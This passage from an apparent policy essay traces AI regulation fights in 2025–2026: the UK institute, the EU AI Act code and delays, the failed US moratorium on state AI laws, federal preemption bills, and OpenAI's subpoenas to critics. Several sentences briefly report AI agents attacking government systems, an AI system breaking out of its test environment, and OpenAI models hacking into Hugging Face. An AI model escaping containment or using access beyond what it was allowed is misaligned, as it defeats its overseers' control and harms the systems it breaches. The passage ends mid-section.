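American pressure probably affected the British institute's new name and the sentence about free speech. The renaming came soon after Vance's speech, which suggests that Kyle wanted to please Washington, and Vance had just attacked European rules on free speech. But ministers had also published a plan for AI-led growth in January, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. There is little sign that American pressure changed which models the institute tested or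 how.

### A request to withhold models

The Trump administration applied more direct pressure in September 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A British official confirmed the request. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model.

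By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

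Britain receives models under voluntary agreements, so a private request from Washington could threaten its work more than any change of name. The evidence of American influence is also much stronger here than for the renaming. A British official confirmed a specific request, and British ministers credited talks with the US government when access resumed.

### The European rules for general-purpose models

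The European Union had passed the AI Act in 2024, so it did not have to rely on companies' goodwill. The act sets separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

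The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of a code of practice explaining how developers could comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft. The Commission published the final version anyway on 10 July.

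Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers must assess. The final list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Europe narrowed its idea of frontier safety much as Britain did, although the AI Act deals with discrimination elsewhere.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Both companies must still comply with the law, so Meta has to show compliance in some other way. The split among the largest firms is evidence against any simple version of Vance's claim that incumbents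 want regulation.

### The campaign to "stop the clock"

A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk uses and general-purpose models, and argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding back European firms. Many of the companies would use AI rather than build it. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause.

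In November 2025 the Commission proposed one after all, though only for high-risk uses. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its AI amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
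| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The companies had requested a two-year delay. They got 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second, but no delay for general-purpose models. People worried about discrimination by hiring software therefore lost more than people worried about loss of control.

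The companies' letter very likely helped, since the Commission moved towards granting a request it had publicly refused four months earlier. But the standards bodies were also far behind schedule on the technical standards for complying with the rules. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on Europe's economy, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The Commission might have delayed those rules even without the letter, because they would have been difficult to enforce before the standards were finished.

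American influence is harder to show. On the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. This was probably not a response to the speech, because the announcement came in an annual work programme that officials must have drafted beforehand. In November, Lutnick openly linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to looser EU digital rules, but the Commission had proposed the Omnibus days earlier. The Commission's officials knew the administration's views well before then, so the pressure may still have mattered. It did not stop the rules for frontier developers, if that was Washington's main aim.

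Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission has yet to show that it will use these powers against an American company during a trade dispute.

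### The British bill that has not arrived

Britain has no equivalent powers. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan that July, but no bill followed. On 24 February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. The report is better evidence of American influence than the renaming, though it relies on unnamed sources and ministers were also involved in a long dispute over AI and copyright.

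Pressure for a bill grew again in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had attacked government systems abroad. Narayan resisted, arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but it can buy licences and train legally. Copyright law also does nothing to make a model safe once it exists, and the models that worried people most came from American companies.

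On 12 October Narayan offered a smaller step, a plan to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Ministers would look at the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and at systems that evade human oversight. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or duty on AI developers (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026).

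On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out gaps in Britain's AI rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of a statutory right to examine models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system. With a right to examine models, the institute would not have to depend entirely on voluntary agreements, though Britain might still struggle to enforce that right against a developer whose staff and computers were all in the United States.

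On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a letter in which the institute said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. But he presented these four principles as terms for a "Manchester Compact" that the G20 group of large economies would agree in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact would need the support of Trump, who had already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

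## The attempt to override state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so most binding rules for American developers come from the states. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to stop the states from enforcing nearly all of their AI laws for ten years. They put this moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium took up about 450 words of the 1,038-page bill, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025).

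### What the states would have lost

The House text, archived in AGORA, a public collection of AI legislation, as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but the ban covered future laws too, so it would have blocked enforcement of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which were not yet law.

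The third category in that list, "automated decision system", was very broad. It covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A bank's credit score and software that ranks job applicants would both count, even if nobody involved thinks of them as AI.

The text had two exceptions. States could enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help AI spread, for example by speeding up permits. But even these laws could not set requirements on design, data handling or liability unless federal law did so too, or unless a general law treated comparable software in the same way. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. Under a literal reading, an ordinary consumer protection law would fail the first condition, because its purpose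 is to protect consumers. A defender of the text could reply that such a law does not regulate AI, and the courts would have had to decide.

States could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. This exception would have given states that wanted to keep their AI rules an incentive to make violations a crime, even though the measure was meant to lighten the burden on companies.

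Some critics overstated what the text would do. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website warned that state limits on interest rates could not be enforced against lenders that used AI. But a cap on interest rates applies to every lender and does not mention AI, so a lender would have struggled to show that the cap regulated its software. The analysis's warning about privacy laws was more plausible, at least for laws that give people rights over automated decisions.

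### Budget rules and broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans had 53 seats. Budget bills can pass by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are not really about the budget. Any senator can object to such a provision. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, then advises on whether it breaks the rule, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), written by a group that opposed the moratorium, notes that the vice president can overrule the parliamentarian but that nobody had done so in 50 years.

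House drafters tied the moratorium to the budget by attaching it to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI. IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025) reported supporters' claim that the department could not do this under a patchwork of state laws. The argument was weak, because a state law on hiring software does not stop a federal department from replacing an old database. LawAI, a legal think tank, called the ban clearly incompatible with the reconciliation rules. The House passed the whole package anyway on 22 May, by 215 votes to 214.

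Senator Ted Cruz, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision in June to satisfy the Byrd Rule. His version made a ten-year pause in enforcing state AI laws a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, rather than forbidding enforcement outright. BEAD pays for internet connections in places that lack them. It already had $42.45 billion, and the bill would add $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The parliamentarian accepted this version on 21 June, so it needed only a simple majority. Axios (2025) reported that the text now used the term "temporary pause" instead of moratorium.

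Senators then argued over how much of the money the condition covered. Cruz said it applied only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said Cruz was still holding $42 billion "hostage" (Senate Commerce Committee, *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old*, 2025).

Another critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website used Utah to show how a state could lose money it had already been awarded. If Utah did not comply with the pause, the federal agency running BEAD could cancel the state's $317 million award, then offer the money back with the AI condition attached. If Utah refused, the money could go only to states that had certified that they would pause their own AI rules.

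The parliamentarian reopened her review and ruled that the condition could apply only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). That took away most of the condition's force, because an even split would give each of the fifty states $10 million, which a state that cared about its AI laws could have turned down. The ban that the House had voted for a month earlier gave states no way to opt out.

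### The arguments over one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium argued that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025). A developer offers the same model in every state, so one strict state can in effect set the rules for the whole country.

Companies mostly complained about the cost of following many laws at once. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify a user's age while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Companies can usually deal with differing laws by obeying the strictest one,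 but that doesn't work here. Schruers added that such conflicts would be most expensive for small businesses, which might leave some states.

CCIA's figures are weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported the group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI. Nearly all of the saving therefore depends on the assumption that state laws greatly slow adoption, and the two sides disagree about that. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131.

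The third argument was competition with China. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts who is writing a federal AI bill, says the Trump administration has argued that even basic transparency rules would give up America's lead. She replied that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force since January 2026 and that the state was still home to many of the leading companies. Her reply is evidence against the claim that any rule is dangerous, but it doesn't show that stricter rules would be harmless, since SB 53 is mild and had been in force for less than a year. The moratorium would also have stopped states from regulating insurance algorithms and political deepfakes, which have little to do with a race against China.

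Opponents' main objection was that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Cochrane made this case to conservative readers in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, published on the Fox News website in June 2025, and also appealed to the states' right to govern themselves. The objection applies even if everything Moreno and Schruers said is true. A single national standard would solve the problem of conflicting state laws, but the moratorium did not contain one.

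Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, has suggested that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states keep responsibility for children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. This is more sensible than either a blanket ban on state AI laws or fifty separate regimes for frontier models, though a chatbot that helps a teenager build a weapon would fall under both federal and state responsibility.

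### The opposition and the 99–1 vote

By the end of June 2025 the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. In early June, 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent had signed a letter of opposition. These officials also had an interest in the outcome, since they were defending their own powers. Still, Republican senators could not dismiss the opposition as Democratic hostility to Trump when it included 17 governors of their own party.

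Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that Cruz's text would undermine state laws on children's safety online and consumer privacy. She negotiated a compromise with him that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey and Maine Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the pause. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

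The idea was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Only Tillis voted against the amendment, so even Cruz voted to delete the provision he had spent weeks rewriting. Republicans who liked the pause had little to gain from voting to keep it once they were clearly going to lose.

If all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to remove the pause on state AI laws, its opponents needed four Republicans to join them. Blackburn and Collins put their names on the amendment, so two more would have been enough. Had Blackburn kept to her deal with Cruz, the opponents would have needed three others besides Collins. The narrow margin on the whole bill probably mattered too. It passed 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and Republican leaders could hardly risk losing a vote on Trump's main bill for the sake of an AI provision.

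The Byrd Rule weakened the provision most over successive drafts, turning a nationwide ban into a condition on broadband grants and then shrinking the grants. Blackburn's objections about children and privacy halved the length of the pause, and the provision fell within hours after she gave up on the compromise. The letters from governors and attorneys general very likely made it easier for Republicans to oppose the pause, but the timing alone does not show that they changed any particular vote.

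The reasons these senators gave had little to do with fear of advanced AI. Cantwell talked about consumers and rural broadband, and Markey warned of a "Dark Age" for the environment, children and marginalised communities. People who worried about losing control of AI got what they wanted mainly because others, with more familiar worries, defended the states' right to legislate. The large majority that formed in July 2025 had not agreed to regulate frontier models.

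### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

Supporters of preemption kept trying. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that wrote the moratorium, promised to "work it" until Congress preempted the states, and technology investors began funding super PACs. Late in 2025, by Trahan's account, the White House tried and failed to add the ban to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year and is reluctant to block it, much as Republicans were reluctant to block Trump's budget. Both times, supporters tried to pass preemption as part of a bill that members wanted for other reasons.

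Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main provisions. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the part of the broadband money not spent on building networks.

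The order's funding provision revived Cruz's idea but applied it to the existing program, whereas the parliamentarian had let Cruz attach his condition only to new money. A president doesn't need the parliamentarian's approval for an executive order, but he cannot use one to repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out within days. A state law stays in force unless the task force persuades a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

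The administration later tried to give judges grounds to find such a conflict. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In any case, a policy statement is weaker than a statute, because it gives courts the agency's interpretation of the law without changing the law itself.

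Federal pressure seems to have worked in some states. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on giving people notice. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, though Colorado's legislators may have had doubts of their own.

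Utah is a clearer case because the White House intervened directly and in writing. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee with no votes against. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the state senate.

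In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in Utah's Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. One primary is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since they had other reasons to choose between the two men, but it suggests that defying the White House on this subject did not ruin Fiefia's career. He plans to bring the bill back.

Trade groups acting on their own had less success in Connecticut. CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. As a Democrat, Lamont had less reason than Utah's Republicans to worry about what the industry's allies in Washington thought.

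### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that included federal rules, which the 2025 moratorium had not. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that she came to support it because of the announcement that Anthropic's Mythos model had groundbreaking hacking abilities. If so, that announcement contributed more to the deal than a year of lobbying.

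The strictest duties in the 269-page Great American AI Act applied to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, these companies would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They would also have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day.

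They would also have had to hire a private auditor, licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to check whether they were following their plans and whether the plans were good enough. The second check would have gone well beyond SB 53. The draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year, compared with the $15 million that Trahan's office said the centre was receiving.

In return, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, sorts the state laws into three groups.

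| Treatment under the draft | State laws |
|---|---|
| Replaced by a federal version | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 |
| Overridden | California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated images, audio and video |
| Left in place | Laws on the use or release of AI; general laws on civil rights, privacy, labour and copyright; product liability claims |

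State attorneys general could have enforced the federal version of the frontier laws, received the audit reports and sought court orders, so critics overstated their case when they called "federalising" a polite word for abolishing the laws. But state legislatures would have lost the power to make the rules stricter. New York's governor, for instance, wants to build on the RAISE Act, and under the draft she would probably have had to wait three years, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI".

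Two trade groups for software and technology companies supported the draft, but it pleased few people outside the industry. Hendrix (2026) recorded in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that its preemption clause was criticised by the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and by the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue". Another group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

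On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws. This fear was reasonable, because the line between developing a model and using it is easy to blur. For example, a state might forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm in conversations with children. That law would regulate a product in use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. Its lawyers could then argue that the state was regulating development.

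Lawmakers then split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, kept the safety rules for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would leave in place state protections for children and state rules on government purchasing. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One of its Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

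The package moved slowly even with sponsors from both parties. Several of the other bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

### After the November 2026 election

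The election changed who had to make concessions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had a major influence on their vote. The poll combined the two subjects, so it can't show how many of these voters were thinking about frontier models and how many about data centres being built near their homes.

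On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reversed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. She now proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and override only state laws that protect people less. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

She also wants stricter federal rules. In her December essay, she proposed placing independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and making developers report near misses. Under her proposal, the government could order a company to fix a specific problem, or pause a model if its developer did not do enough about catastrophic risk.

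A federal floor would give the industry much less than it has been asking for since 2025. If California and New York both went beyond the federal minimum in different ways, companies would still have to follow three sets of rules. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective", which is not always obvious. For example, a state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but let companies keep the results secret. Butler thinks Congress could avoid many of these problems by matching the strongest state protections, so that states would have less reason to add their own.

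Democrats need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to pass such a law. If Trump vetoes the bill, an override takes two-thirds of each house, and Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and as many as 31 short in the House. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto gives Congress a reason to settle for light rules.

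The veto only partly protects Trump's position, because he needs Congress to pass a statute that overrides state AI laws. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* judged such a statute "far less likely" after the election and advised companies to keep preparing for state laws. Until January 2029, though, the administration can keep suing states and withholding broadband money under Executive Order 14365 without a vote in Congress.

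## Subpoenas, accusations and a Pentagon ban

The fights over SB 1047 and preemption were about the text of laws. In 2025 and 2026, companies and officials also pressured particular organisations. OpenAI sent legal demands to small nonprofits that had criticised it, a White House adviser accused Anthropic of frightening the public for profit, and the Pentagon barred Anthropic from military work.

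### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later sued it over its plans to become a more ordinary company. Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. In August 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Parties to a lawsuit can subpoena outsiders who may hold evidence.

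OpenAI suspected that rivals were behind its critics. It asked for any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, according to a San Francisco Standard report that the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #15*. It also asked about Meta, but Gizmodo reported that Calvin had no such documents. Calvin said OpenAI also wanted his private messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, received a nearly identical subpoena. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI demanded all the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

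Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was preserving evidence for the Musk case. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin, and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards.

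Kwon's explanation fits some of the requests but not others. If Musk had secretly paid for a brief supporting his own lawsuit, the judge would have wanted to know. But OpenAI could have learned that from Encode's funding records, without reading Calvin's messages about a safety bill. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted that even the funding question was relevant, and told The Verge that the suspected links looked very speculative (*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). Johnston said his group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

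Under federal rules, someone who receives a subpoena for documents can object in writing and then withhold them unless a judge orders otherwise. Calvin said that Encode refused to produce its messages about SB 53. He also said that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's wider conduct in gathering evidence for the Musk case, which gives the recipients some support but does not settle whether these particular subpoenas were improper. OpenAI had won the trial against Musk by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but that does not settle the question either, because the trial was about Musk's claims and not about who paid for Encode.

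The recipients faced legal bills whichever way they responded. Grimmelmann pointed out that complying would mean long searches through their records, and asking a judge to cancel the subpoenas would cost about as much. Johnston said in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena. OpenAI may not have foreseen this, but a small group without insurance takes a serious risk whenever it criticises a company that can afford to sue.

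There is little sign that the subpoenas changed policy. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and The Midas Project was still publicising a Senate hearing on AI a year later.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, which argued that some fear of advanced AI was appropriate. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. He further accused it of keeping Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", as Pigman (2026) reported in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*.

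Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement a week later. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies, but would have preferred a single federal standard. He also listed areas where Anthropic and the Trump administration agreed, including the company's work for the Pentagon.

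Sacks's charge combines several claims, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI, or warns about them because it profits from doing so.
2. Politicians respond with the rules that Anthropic wants.
3. Those rules cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic.
4. The public would be better off without them.

The charge that AI companies exaggerate the risks has become harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the incident doesn't settle whether the warnings are marketing. The blogger thezvi argues that AI companies discourage their staff from speaking about existential risk, which would be odd if the warnings were marketing, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so that they can talk. The resignations are good evidence that those employees are sincere.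 The discouragement is weaker evidence against a marketing motive, since a company using the warnings as marketing would also want to control who speaks.

Anthropic did ask for SB 53, and it had hired people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute. But it did not start the surge in state AI bills. It refused to support SB 1047 as first written, and most of the more than 1,100 state bills of 2025 did not concern frontier models.

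The claim about costs is the easiest to check, because the thresholds are in the bills. SB 1047 had a $100 million floor on training costs, and SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model falls far below both thresholds. The covered companies include OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic.

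A more careful version of the charge is still plausible. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion, so a fixed cost still favours the largest covered firms. Anthropic also had a published safety policy before SB 53 required one, so the law meant less new work for Anthropic than for a company with no policy. But OpenAI and Google had published policies too, so requiring one was a poor way to hurt Anthropic's main rivals.

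The large developers' opposition to SB 1047 supports the same conclusion. The proposal that best fits Sacks's charge came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a federal agency should license powerful models. Unlike a duty to publish a safety plan, a licensing requirement can keep a competitor out of the market altogether.

Whether the public would be better off without the rules depends on how dangerous frontier models are and how well the rules work, not on Anthropic's motives. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans increased their sales. The bootleggers' profit was not evidence that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

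Researchers who study capture in AI policy mostly worry about the opposite result. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and three co-authors asked 17 experts on American AI policy which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts were most concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others.

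| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers get | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The study records what 17 people believed, so it can't show how often any of these channels changed a policy. The experts also spoke before the super PACs, the preemption campaign and SB 53. Later events mostly fit their fear of weak rules. For example, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, alleged in 2025 that AI developers had special access to the people drafting the code of practice and had used it to weaken the code.

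### Who pays for the safety groups

A related charge is that a few rich donors pay for the safety movement and put its people into government. Besides the $97 million for the Georgetown centre and the $16 million connected to RAND, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit laboratory. In 2021 Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service.

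The groups reply that accepting a grant does not mean taking instructions from the donor. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan, and Ben Buchanan described his work in Biden's White House in similar terms. Donors have also funded people who now disagree with each other. For example, Open Philanthropy's money helped OpenAI grow, and OpenAI later subpoenaed safety groups.

These replies address the idea of a secret plan better than the problem of concentrated funding. When a few donors supply most of a field's money, they decide which questions get studied and who can make a career there, even if they don't tell anyone what to conclude. Wei's experts called this agenda-setting when companies did it, and there is no reason to treat philanthropists differently. A donor with shares in Anthropic has a sharper conflict of interest, because he could profit from rules his grantees recommend.

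A fellow paid by an outside nonprofit can bring expertise a congressional office could not afford, but the office should disclose who pays, which would not require subpoenas. OpenAI's broad demands were also a poor test of the donor theory, since the two groups that responded most publicly said they had never received the money OpenAI was looking for.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

By the autumn of 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and the Pentagon had banned its products, which is evidence against the claim that the company had captured its regulators.

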